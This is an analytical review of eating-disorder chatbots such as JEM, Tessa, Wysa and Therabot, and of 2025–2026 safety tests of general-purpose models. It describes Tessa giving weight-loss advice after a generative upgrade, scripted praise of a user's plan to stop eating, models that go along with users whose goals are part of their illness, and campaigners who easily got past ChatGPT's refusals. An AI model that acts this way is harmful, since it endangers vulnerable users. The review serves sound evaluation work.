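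- **Personalised recommendations** pointed the user to suitable services.
- **Repeated administration** meant that Alex returned later with check-ins and reminders.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the 16 possible combinations of four components, each of which was either included or left out. Each combination had only about 13 people. But about half of all participants received any given component, so the researchers could test it by comparing about 100 people who had it with about 100 who did not.

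Only the check-ins made people more likely to report using mental health services during the 14-week study. They also slowed a decline in how important change seemed to people and how ready they felt for it. Psychoeducation had no effect on anything the researchers measured.

Participants who received motivational interviewing found Alex more helpful than other participants did, but their attitudes to change declined more. A chatbot can evidently please its users without moving them towards treatment, so satisfaction scores, including JEM's, are not enough to show this kind of progress.

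The Alex results raise doubts about how much JEM can help. Much of JEM's content is psychoeducation, the component with no detectable effect, and JEM cannot send reminders because its users are anonymous. But Alex's participants had just taken a test that suggested they had an eating disorder, and they may already have known much of what the chatbot told them. A parent who opens JEM without knowing the warning signs has more to learn. With 205 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small benefit. The trial does not show whether Alex as a whole works better than no chatbot, because it was designed to help choose components. The researchers planned to test the finished version in a separate study.

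In November 2026, King's College London announced a newer trial, of FREED-Mobile (FREED-M), which has a similar aim but is not a chatbot. It uses short animated videos and psychoeducation to help people aged 16 to 25 recognise an eating disorder and consider seeking help. Morrow (2026) reports in *New smartphone tool could help young people seek support for eating disorders* that the tool could improve motivation and readiness to seek help. The comparison group had access to the website of Beat, a British eating disorder charity.

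*A randomised controlled feasibility trial of FREED-Mobile, a smartphone friendly decision tool* reports less encouraging results in its abstract. After four weeks, FREED-M users were slightly more motivated than the comparison group (d = 0.27). By week 12 the difference had disappeared (d = −0.02), and readiness to change was if anything a little lower among FREED-M users. These figures could be too high or too low because 112 of the 184 participants (61%) had dropped out by then. The researchers designed the study mainly to find out whether a larger trial was possible.

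*Shortening duration of untreated illness in young people* reports that the team planned for 116 participants and assigned 204, of whom 20 turned out to be fraudulent. An online trial of JEM that kept users anonymous would need a way to deal with fraudulent participants.

The Beat website is a particularly relevant comparison because NEDIC presents JEM as an easier way to find what is already on NEDIC's site. A fair test of the Canadian version would therefore compare how well people do after using JEM with how well they do after browsing the site. Judging by FREED-M, the difference could be small and brief.

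### Tessa and the prevention of eating disorders

JEM's makers hope to prevent eating disorders as well as support people who have them. The best evidence that a chatbot can prevent them comes from the original, scripted version of Tessa. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 700 women at high risk. Half used Tessa and half went on a waiting list.

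The women were 21 on average, and about 85% were White, according to MDedge. Tessa delivered an established CBT-based prevention programme in eight sessions. The researchers encouraged two conversations a week, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, so the programme would take about a month, a much larger commitment than one of JEM's exercises.

Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group than on the waiting list (d = 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six). Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (d = 0.29), but the difference was not significant at six. Tessa made no difference to depression or anxiety. Its eight sessions also did not change how far women had adopted thinness as their own ideal, which is slightly discouraging for "Challenging beauty", JEM's exercise on beauty ideals.

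After six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Odds are the number of people who stay well divided by the number who do not. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 80% of women on the waiting list stayed well. Their odds would be 80 to 20, or 4. The odds for Tessa users would be 2.13 times that, or about 8.5, which means that around 89% would have stayed well. On these assumptions, Tessa would have prevented about nine cases for every 100 women who used it.

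Halving the odds of illness would be an excellent result for such a cheap programme, but it is a little hard to reconcile with the other results. A d of 0.2 is a small change in the concerns that Tessa was supposed to reduce, so the effect on illness seems surprisingly large. Perhaps the programme helped most among women close to the diagnostic threshold, where a small improvement can determine whether someone meets it. The researchers conclude only that Tessa "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders.

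The Tessa trial's main weakness is its use of a waiting list as the control group. Women who had used Tessa for a month knew that the researchers hoped they would feel better, and women on the waiting list knew that they had received nothing. Woodley and colleagues estimate that participants' wish to please researchers probably shifts results in online experiments by at most a d of about 0.20, which is the size of the effect the trial found on weight and shape concerns. Such a shift is unlikely to last six months, but the trial's design does not rule it out.

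Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that the online programme had been more effective when a human moderator gave feedback and encouragement, but that the team turned to a chatbot, Tessa, because moderators are hard to provide for large numbers of people. Human support also appeared to help in a small trial of a self-help app for teenagers, *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Preliminary Effectiveness of a Mobile App for Teens* (2026). Binge eating fell in all the groups that received an intervention, but fastest among teenagers who also had a coach.

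### Topity and other short body image exercises

Topity is the chatbot most similar in content to JEM's ten exercises. It is rule-based, has some game-like features and leads teenagers through microinterventions meant to improve body image and mood within minutes. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health at Scale* (Matheson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Topity with 1,715 people aged 13 to 18. One group could use Topity for 72 hours, while the other only answered questionnaires. The researchers followed both groups for a month.

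Of the 858 teenagers in the Topity group, 531 (62%) never took up the chatbot. Of the 327 who did, 258 finished at least one exercise, and the average was five.

After an exercise, users' ratings of their current body image improved by a d of 0.30, and their ratings of their mood by 0.28. These figures are similar in kind to JEM's own ratings, because the comparison group had no chatbot and so presumably no equivalent moment to rate. The results for how the teenagers felt about their bodies in general are more informative, and they showed an advantage over the comparison group of between 0.10 and 0.26. These benefits are small, but the exercises take only a few minutes and a chatbot can offer them to a great many people.

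Expectation could account for some of the results, because the comparison group received no activity. The low uptake also makes them hard to apply to teenagers in general, because the people who opened Topity were probably those most interested in it.

Nearly half the participants were boys, which is unusual in this field, and the benefits did not differ by gender. Only 13 boys and men answered JEM's main survey, so this finding is about the only evidence that exercises like JEM's might also suit boys and men.

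Reviews of short body image programmes have also found small effects. One systematic review, *Interventions That Use Highly Visual Social Media Platforms*, covered programmes for teenagers and young adults on image-heavy platforms. Body image improved slightly after every type of programme, but half of the studies had no random assignment.

In *Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults*, Liu, Yang and colleagues covered a wider range of tools, including websites, apps, videos, podcasts and chatbots. They found small to medium benefits for body dissatisfaction, self-esteem, depression and other outcomes. They warned that results varied a lot between studies and that publication bias may have inflated the average, since researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a benefit.

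*The Effectiveness of Body Image Flexibility Interventions in Youth*, a meta-analysis, found smaller improvements in randomised trials, which provide a proper comparison, than in other studies. Body image flexibility means being able to have an unpleasant thought about one's body without letting it dictate what one does, which is close to what JEM's ACT techniques teach. JEM's ratings would very likely also show smaller improvements in a randomised trial, although nobody can say by how much.

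Most of these studies compared an exercise with little or nothing, but a few used a stronger comparison. In *Brief Mindfulness Meditation Protects Chinese Young Women's Body Image*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked 168 women to listen to ten minutes of audio before they looked at idealised bodies on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. One group heard a mindfulness meditation and the other heard a text on natural history. Zhang and Zhang concluded that meditation offered some protection. This is close to the situation that first gave Sharp the idea for her chatbot, but the women meditated before they looked at the pictures, whereas someone who opens JEM has usually already seen such images.

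*Randomized Trial of a Digital Single-Session Intervention for Body Image* describes an even closer match between groups. All 218 participants, LGBTQ+ teenagers with body image and mood concerns, did an online session with the same structure. One version covered body neutrality, or caring less about appearance, and the other imitated supportive therapy, in which a therapist mainly listens and encourages. Because both groups have reason to expect help, a difference between them is much more likely to come from the content. JEM's makers could use this design fairly cheaply by writing a second set of scripts.

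### Therabot, a generative chatbot

All the chatbots in the trials above followed scripts, but Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States, is generative. Its makers trained its language model on examples of good therapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, published in NEJM AI. The 210 adult participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list.

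Among participants at risk of an eating disorder, scores for concern about weight and body image fell by 9.8 points after four weeks in the Therabot group and by 1.7 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 10.2 and 3.7 points, so the waiting-list group had improved more than a third as much as the Therabot group.

The effect in this group was good, and larger than Tessa's effect on similar concerns. Dividing the difference in points by the standard deviation of the changes gives a d of about 0.57 at four weeks and 0.44 at eight. The researchers report a d of 0.63 to 0.82, which would be three or four times Tessa's, but they derived it from odds ratios.

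The difference may not be due to the language model. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, far longer than anyone is likely to spend with JEM. They may have done so because it could respond to whatever they wrote, which would be an advantage of a generative design, but no group in the trial used a scripted chatbot for comparison. The eating disorder result also comes from only part of the sample and concerns people at risk, not people who were ill. As in the Tessa trial, the control group was on a waiting list, so participants' expectations may have affected the results.

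Staff also supervised the conversations, contacting participants who expressed suicidal thoughts and correcting Therabot when it gave improper advice. The trial therefore supports a generative chatbot under close supervision in a study of a few hundred people. It provides little evidence about how safe the same chatbot would be on an open website at night, as JEM is used.

### Which results could apply to JEM

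The tools differ from JEM in how long people use them, who uses them and what they contain:

| | Typical use | Users | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | A few messages or a five-minute exercise | Anyone, without signing up | Psychoeducation and coping exercises |
| Topity | About five exercises in three days | Brazilian teenagers | Body image exercises |
| ED ESSI | One 30-minute session | Patients waiting for treatment | Psychoeducation, formulation and goal setting |
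| Tessa | Eight sessions | Women at high risk | CBT-based prevention programme |
| Alex | A conversation, with reminders for some | Adults who screened positive and were not in treatment | Encouragement to seek treatment |
| Therabot | More than six hours over several weeks | Adults with symptoms or at high risk | Open-ended conversation |

Topity's results are the most likely to apply to JEM, at least for teenagers who do several of its exercises. They suggest a small improvement in how young people feel about their bodies. Someone who does only one exercise would probably improve less.

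ED ESSI makes it more plausible that people with a diagnosed eating disorder will work through scripted material from a chatbot and benefit from it. Its effect on symptoms may not carry over to JEM, because JEM has no formulation and sets no goal, and most of its users do not have an upcoming appointment with a psychologist. JEM sessions also tend to be short, so a typical visitor sees only a fraction of what an ED ESSI user works through in half an hour.

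Safety is also easier to manage in a trial like this one. ED ESSI users logged in with a password, and the chatbot could alert the research team if somebody seemed to be at risk. It did so once. Because the researchers knew who the participant was, they could ask what had happened, and the participant explained that they had set off the alert by accident.

Tessa's apparent success at prevention should not count as evidence for JEM, because JEM does not contain the programme that Tessa delivered. Therabot's results do not apply to JEM's current scripts either, though they may become relevant if JEM's makers add a generative component.

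JEM is also meant to help people who are worried about somebody else, but none of these trials tested chatbots with that group. A trial for them would have to measure different things, such as whether a parent can recognise warning signs or has taken a child to the doctor.

Evidence on teenagers should improve. Fitzsimmons-Craft is leading a randomised trial of a prevention chatbot at Washington University in St. Louis, and a registry entry on Syfrah lists it as recruiting. The planned sample is 400 Americans aged 13 to 17 who are at risk of an eating disorder but do not have one, according to Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot*. Many of JEM's users are about that age. However, participants will know which group they are in, so the effects of expectation will be as hard to rule out as they were for ED ESSI and Tessa.

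## Harm and benefit when chatbots were released to the public

In most of these trials, researchers knew who the participants were and could contact them. JEM's users are strangers who find it on a website, so studies of chatbots in everyday use are a closer comparison. Such studies are rare, and the most relevant ones report that users improved but can't show that the chatbot caused it. The evidence of harm is clearer, because Tessa, the prevention chatbot that had done well in a trial of 700 women, later gave dieting advice to visitors to a charity's website.

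### Wysa and the single-session Tessa course

Wysa is a mental health app that, like JEM, does not ask for a name or an account. Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian (2018), in *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*, studied 129 people who used it in the summer of 2017. All had given the most severe answers to two depression screening questions and had filled in a full depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers compared 108 heavy users, who opened the app on both questionnaire days and at least once in between, with 21 light users, who opened it only on those two days.

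Depression scores fell by 5.8 points among heavy users and by 3.5 among light users. The light users had barely used the app, so Inkster and colleagues attribute their improvement to regression to the mean, which they suspect also contributed to the heavy users' improvement. The difference between the groups was 2.3 points, or a Cohen's d of about 0.35 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The "moderate effect size of 0.63" in the abstract is the probability that a randomly chosen heavy user improved more than a randomly chosen light user (0.5 would mean no difference), not a Cohen's d.

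Even this difference is statistically weak. The reported P value of .03 matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The usual two-sided test on the same figures gives about .06. When the researchers included people with somewhat milder symptoms, the P value rose to .06 and then .09.

The larger problem is that users chose how much to use Wysa. Someone whose mood is already lifting may have more energy to open an app, so recovery could have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Heavy users may also have been more determined to get better, or had more help from friends. The results leave out people who gave up on the app before the second questionnaire. Some of the authors worked for Wysa.

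A later randomised trial did little to settle whether Wysa relieves depression, which is still unknown. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered Wysa to some patients waiting for talking therapy in London and not to others. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups. The researchers sought 480 participants but recruited only 76, of whom 46 finished. The results are compatible with a two-point benefit, which the researchers had considered worthwhile, and equally with a two-point harm. The patients also had milder depression than the 2017 users.

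JEM's makers could not even compare heavy users with light ones, because JEM does not recognise people who come back.

In the other study, published in 2023, Nemesure and colleagues offered a shortened Tessa, a single-session "mini-course", to people they reached through searches on social media. Body image improved moderately and motivation to change improved slightly, according to Sharp and colleagues. The study did not randomly assign people, so, as with JEM's exercise ratings, some might have felt better without the chatbot. The researchers also screened people before letting them start, which a public website like JEM's does not do.

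### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

Three organisations shared responsibility for Tessa. University researchers, including the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, wrote its programme. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, helped pay for it and put it on its website in February 2022. The software company Cass, formerly X2AI, ran it free of charge. NEDA offered Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those who seemed to have one already.

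Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told The Wall Street Journal that the company added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022 (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023). Elsewhere, he described the change as part of a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now write replies that no eating disorder expert had read, and visitors to the website had no obvious way to tell.

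The problem became public in May 2023, largely because of a row over the closure of NEDA's telephone helpline. On 24 May, the American radio network NPR reported that NEDA was closing the helpline after more than 20 years. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, had told the helpline's volunteers in a March email that the charity would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and had named Tessa. She later said that Tessa was never meant to replace human contact and that people had confused two separate decisions, though her email makes that confusion understandable.

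The news prompted many people to try Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field who had been ill herself since childhood. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), she asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details, Tessa gave her weight-loss advice that included numerical targets. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, tried Tessa after seeing Maxwell's account and received similar advice.

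Doctors might consider some of this advice safe for a person who needs to lose weight for medical reasons, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Here it came from a charity that people with eating disorders had good reason to trust. Maxwell posted about the conversation on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours, on 30 May.

### What the charity and the company said

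HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) reports NEDA's first explanation, in which Thompson said that Tessa had been "attacked" and that Cass blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick it. Traffic had risen by 600%, and some of the new visitors may well have tried to provoke bad answers. But Maxwell's opening question was innocent, so trickery does not explain what happened to her.

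Cass's account also changed. Rauws at first said that the company was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. Thompson passed his statement to TheWrap for *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. When The Wall Street Journal asked whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, Rauws said that some of the company's chatbots had generative features, but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. In its next report, about a week later, the newspaper reported that he had confirmed it was.

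NEDA and Cass still disagreed about whether NEDA had agreed to the upgrade. Rauws said that NEDA's contract allowed it. Thompson said that nobody had consulted NEDA, that it would not have approved, and that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". None of the news reports quotes the contract, so an outsider can't tell who was right. Either way, NEDA believed that it was offering a chatbot without generative AI.

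Rauws also pointed out that Cass had restricted the generative component to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, and that Tessa had advised users to consult a healthcare provider about weight loss. These safeguards were poorly suited to the danger, because a reputable source on general health may recommend losing weight, and adding a disclaimer leaves that recommendation in place.

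How often Tessa gave harmful replies is also disputed. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk to an individual user, because the 25,000 messages must have included many on harmless subjects, and the rate among people who asked about food or weight was presumably higher. Cass also did the count itself, and Gizmodo reported Maxwell's objection that outsiders could not know how many earlier users had received similar replies.

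VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) quotes an email in which Thompson said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and "we hadn't seen anything like that". Yet in October 2022 NEDA had passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity. She had sent screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy and urged her to choose the healthy ones.

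Rauws said that the snack advice in Ostroff's complaint was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written it. If both are right, someone else added a script to the eating disorder programme without its authors' knowledge. Rauws also described another incident, in early 2023, that did involve the generative feature. He said that Cass fixed the problem as soon as NEDA reported it, but Thompson told Michigan Public that she did not know what he was referring to. If his account is correct, NEDA had evidence of the problem months before Maxwell's conversation.

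Both organisations apologised. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had rechecked all its content. As far as Sharp and colleagues knew, it had not returned to public use by July 2026.

### Problems in the scripted version

Tessa made mistakes before anyone added generative AI. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research team read its conversations with 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 messages by the end of May 2020. Seven reviewers looked for replies that were wrong, unkind or confusing, and the team then rewrote the scripts.

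The most worrying mistakes came from scripted praise. When Tessa asked users to name things they liked about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa responded, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked for a healthy eating goal, proposed going without food, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team changed that reply to neutral thanks for thinking about the question, but Chan and colleagues admit that the new reply still didn't address the user's dangerous plan.

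Tessa also misread messages. One user wrote that they were "only hurting" themselves by having negative conversations about bodies, and Tessa asked whether they had thought about taking their life. The user said no, but the conversation kept returning to the same point until they gave up and never came back. Tessa's crisis detector activated nine times during the study, but the paper does not report how many real crises it missed.

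Some repairs created new faults. After the team added a reminder for people who had not entered their study number, Tessa kept messaging users who had asked it to stop. But the repairs helped overall, and the reviewers found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 user messages, from March 2020 onwards. Chan and colleagues recommend that developers keep reading transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished, because later changes can introduce unexpected problems.

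Sharp, Torous and West are right that Tessa was "not truly rule-based". It used AI to judge whether a message was positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the reply about "great qualities", which Sharp and colleagues cite as evidence, was a fixed script that Tessa gave whatever the user had written, and the team used the AI to help correct it. A purely rule-based chatbot such as JEM could make the same mistake.

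Their stronger argument is that nobody can assume a chatbot will give the same results after a software upgrade. The evidence for Tessa had this problem. The women in the trial had used a version with prepared replies, and their results gave NEDA a good reason to offer it to the public. Cass then changed how the chatbot produced its answers, while its name and place on the website stayed the same. The trial was still good evidence about the old version, but not about replies that didn't exist when the researchers ran it.

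The division of labour made the change harder to catch. Fitzsimmons-Craft knew the content best but was no longer involved in Tessa's development. Cass controlled the software, and NEDA dealt with the public. Sharp, Torous and West note that users had to report the problem on social media, and they call for testing that would find such problems before users do.

### Could JEM fail in the same way?

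JEM is much less likely than the upgraded Tessa to give weight-loss advice because it has no generative component. Such advice could appear only if somebody wrote it into a script or changed the software. Responsibility is also divided among fewer parties, since Sharp owns and manages JEM.

Sharp still depends on Google and NEDIC. If Google changed how Dialogflow matches messages, a message that now brings up the script on warning signs could bring up a different response. The 2026 evaluation does not describe who must approve changes to JEM or how the team checks them afterwards. As a simple precaution, the team could keep several hundred test messages, including risky ones, and run them through JEM after every update. A written agreement that nobody may switch on generative features without Sharp's and NEDIC's consent would address the kind of dispute that NEDA and Cass had.

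The greatest change to JEM would be the generative component that its makers have suggested for a future version. If they add it, the existing satisfaction scores and exercise ratings will apply only to the older version. They would need to test the new one from the beginning, paying particular attention to its responses about food and weight.

Misread messages are already a risk because JEM's exercises follow the same sequence for everyone. If an exercise invites a typed answer, a hopeful user and a despairing one will get the same response. A writer for Scientific American who tried Wysa and another scripted chatbot found that they replied in much the same way whatever the problem was. Such a reply could hurt a user who has just written that they hate themselves, though it would only irritate someone with a small worry.

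JEM can also miss a crisis, and its makers have not published any test of its risk detector. Inkster and colleagues tested software in Wysa that was meant to detect when users objected to something the chatbot had said. It classified 99.2% of messages correctly but missed 38% of the objections. Only 1.6% of messages were objections, so software that never detected one would have been right more than 98% of the time. Statements about suicide are probably rare in JEM's conversations too, so the share of them that it catches would be a more useful measure than its overall accuracy.

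The Wysa test also left out the 18% of messages that contained emoticons, special characters or several lines of text. A test of JEM should include such messages, because many of JEM's users are teenagers, who presumably write that way.

JEM may also miss medical emergencies caused by eating disorders. Sharp and colleagues describe a detector for suicide and self-harm, but they do not mention physical danger signs such as fainting or chest pain. JEM might send a user who types about fainting to its information on health effects, which would be accurate but too slow. The user would have to think to press the urgent help button instead.

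### What "no adverse events" means

Sharp and colleagues write that users reported no adverse events or harmful replies during the study, and contrast this with what happened to Tessa. JEM had 8,194 sessions over the two six-month periods, so this sounds like strong evidence of safety.

If every harm had been recorded, and there were none in JEM's 8,194 sessions, researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm was below about 1 in 2,700 sessions. At that rate, they would expect about three cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of observations.

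The calculation assumes that the researchers would have learned of any harm that occurred in a session, but they could have missed nearly all of any that JEM caused. Nobody watched the chats or contacted users afterwards, and none of the published survey questions asked whether JEM had upset people or given them bad advice. Few users answered the surveys, and those whom JEM had distressed were probably among the least likely to respond.

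Many harms would also happen after the conversation ended. A user might misunderstand an explanation and eat less the next day, or decide from a general description that they were not ill enough to see a doctor. They might never connect this with JEM, let alone report it.

The upper limit on the rate of harm depends heavily on what share of harms users report. If they reported one in ten, the absence of reports would only put the rate below about 1 in 270 sessions. If they reported one in a hundred, the limit would be about 1 in 27. The true share is unknown for JEM, and if it is close to zero, the absence of reports gives no useful limit.

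NEDA's experience is a good reason not to rely on an absence of complaints as evidence that a chatbot is safe. Thompson believed that more than 5,000 people had used Tessa without a similar problem, although her own charity had passed on a complaint seven months earlier. The harmful advice became known when specialists looked for it and took screenshots. No comparable group has tested JEM. JEM is not unusual in lacking better records, since a review in Psychiatric Times (2025) found no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms anywhere.

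The exercise surveys recorded each respondent's mood before and after, so the researchers could count the people who felt worse, but the paper gives only averages. After "Managing unhelpful thoughts" in Australia, average anxiety fell by 9.1 points, and the published effect size implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If those changes roughly followed a bell curve, about one respondent in six became at least 10 points more anxious despite the average improvement. Some of them may have moved the slider carelessly or been upset by something else, so this does not show that the exercise harmed anyone.

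Reading a sample of conversations would show how often JEM misreads a message or misses a risky one, though too late to help anyone in crisis. Chan and colleagues' reviewers spent at most 60 hours on Tessa's transcripts over six months. JEM recorded 44,554 interactions in its two evaluation periods, fewer than the number of messages Tessa's users sent, and many must have been button presses that take no time to read. At the same pace, a team could check all of them in about 50 hours. JEM's operators would have to keep transcripts and tell users that researchers might read them, which could put off some people who value the privacy.

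## Tests of general-purpose chatbots on eating disorder questions

Someone who finds no answer in JEM's menu can ask a generative chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In tests published in 2026, such chatbots mostly avoided harm when the danger was obvious, but did worse when the only sign of an eating disorder was how a person asked about food, exercise or weight.

### Questions from an eating disorder forum

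The newest test, *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026), used 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community, where people may treat an eating disorder as a goal or an identity rather than an illness. The questions often hint at a disorder through the community's slang or a fear of gaining weight. The researchers put them to three 2026 models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app run on other models, which may do better or worse.

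Another language model, Claude, graded every answer as low, medium or high risk in seven categories, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms. A low-risk grade earned two points, a medium-risk grade one and a high-risk grade none, and the researchers turned the total into a percentage. An answer graded medium risk in all seven categories would score 7 out of 14, or 50%. Answers that contained harmful advice lost points even if they also included a warning.

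The researchers asked each question once on its own and 16 times with a different short profile of an invented user each time. About 70% of the profiles mentioned an eating disorder. With a profile, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without one, scores were six to eight points lower and high-risk answers were about twice as common. Profiles that explicitly mentioned an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points. The models could evidently answer the same question more safely, but often did so only after the user disclosed a disorder. Many people never disclose one because they do not think they are ill or do not want to say so.

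The models also gave safer answers to thin users than to heavier users who asked the same thing. The gap was about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Women got slightly safer answers than men, and White users slightly safer ones than Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points. Part of the gap between thin and heavier users is reasonable, because the thin profiles described people who were already underweight and wanted to lose more weight. But every question came from the same forum, so the heavier users needed caution too. The models seem to have relied too much on body size as a sign of illness.

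The true scores may be somewhat lower. A clinician graded 90 of the answers and agreed with Claude on 74% of the individual grades. Claude was more lenient than the clinician on 18% of grades and stricter on 7%. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the clinician did not see the original questions, and the grading rules depend on what the user has revealed.

### Why ordinary health advice can do harm

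The three models did best at not helping people hide their symptoms. They did worst on general diet and exercise advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. The problem is hard to fix because much of the general advice would be harmless to most people.

Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates for *From Symptoms to Systems* about the risks of generative AI for people vulnerable to eating disorders. From these interviews they drew up the seven categories that Wang and colleagues later used. One category is general health advice, such as a chatbot's suggestion to keep a record of meals. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Private Yet Social* that recording meals is usually harmless or helpful, but can deepen the preoccupation with food that is already a symptom of an eating disorder. Even praise for "healthy eating" can reinforce a perfectionist's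 need for stricter rules.

Relaxation exercises can have the same problem. Many people find it calming to notice sensations in their stomach, but someone who hates that part of their body may find it hard to think about anything else afterwards.

People with eating disorders also often see restricting their food as a personal goal rather than a symptom, so they ask for help reaching it. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the AI safety company mpathic, says in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that a model trained to be helpful tends to agree with the user. This is dangerous when the user's goal is part of the illness.

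Refusing every question about food would not solve the problem, because it would deny people useful information and treat ordinary concerns as signs of illness. If anything, the models that Wang and colleagues tested refused too rarely, flatly turning down only 0.04% of requests, or about 1 in 2,500.

### Long conversations and written cases

Real users often reveal a problem gradually, over many messages. mpathic tried to reproduce this in a test of six major models, published in May 2026. Clinicians wrote conversations containing both open and subtle signs of risk, and trained clinicians scored the replies, according to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026). The company also tested conversations about suicide and misinformation, and eating disorders were the weakest area for all the models.

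GeekWire reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour on eating disorders. GPT-5.2 was good at offering support but was also the most likely to give harmful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with severe cases than with subtle ones. The announcement ranks the models but gives no percentages for how often they struggled. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

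mpathic sells its services to AI companies, including some whose models it may have tested. This could bias it in either direction, since it has reason to please its clients and also reason to show that they still need help.

A study with much more favourable results came out at about the same time. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.4 on two written descriptions of patients, 20 times each. One described a person who restricted their food, in versions that differed only in body weight. The benchmarking study compared the answers with those that human clinicians had given in earlier research:

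| Patient's weight in the description | ChatGPT-5.4 identified a definite or possible eating disorder | Clinicians did so |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT also identified binge eating disorder in the other description every time, compared with 59% of members of the public. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results.

These findings conflict with the forum test less than they appear to. The researchers asked ChatGPT what was wrong with a person, which prompted it to look for an illness. A forum user asks how to reach a goal, so the model has to detect the illness without that prompt. A model could be excellent at diagnosing written cases and still give a dieting tip to someone who asks for one. The study also covers only two cases, and 20 answers to the same case show that a model is consistent, not that it would recognise the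 illness in 20 different people.

### Older results

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave harmful replies within minutes. Particle.news' *New Report Finds ChatGPT Gave Teens Dangerous Self-Harm and Eating-Disorder Advice* puts the rate of harmful replies at 53% across all three topics and adds that the researchers easily got round refusals. That rate comes from prompts that campaigners chose to find failures, and from a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

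CCDH also tested how OpenAI responds to complaints. It reported harmful content through OpenAI's European form from the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin, and got no response to most of its reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, but it suggests that complaints are not a dependable way for a company to learn about harm.

In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues tested three small models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They built 11,712 prompts from templates to vary one detail at a time. A co-author who is an eating disorder clinician read 268 of the answers and judged 44.7% of them safe. About three-quarters of those prompts were deliberately risky, so an ordinary user would probably see a higher share of safe answers. But even for neutral requests, such as what to eat that day, the clinician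 judged around 30% of the advice from Llama and Gemma unsafe.

The refusal rates in the same study are harder to trust. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases counted about 70% of Qwen's answers to the riskiest prompts as complete refusals. The clinician labelled 22 of Qwen's answers to such prompts and found no complete refusals, which would be almost impossible if the program's count were right.

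The clinician judged all the complete refusals safe, but the specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that refusing is not enough and that a good reply also needs empathy. Refusing to answer somebody who has just disclosed an eating disorder avoids giving bad advice, but it may also discourage that person from telling anyone else.

### What AI companies have published

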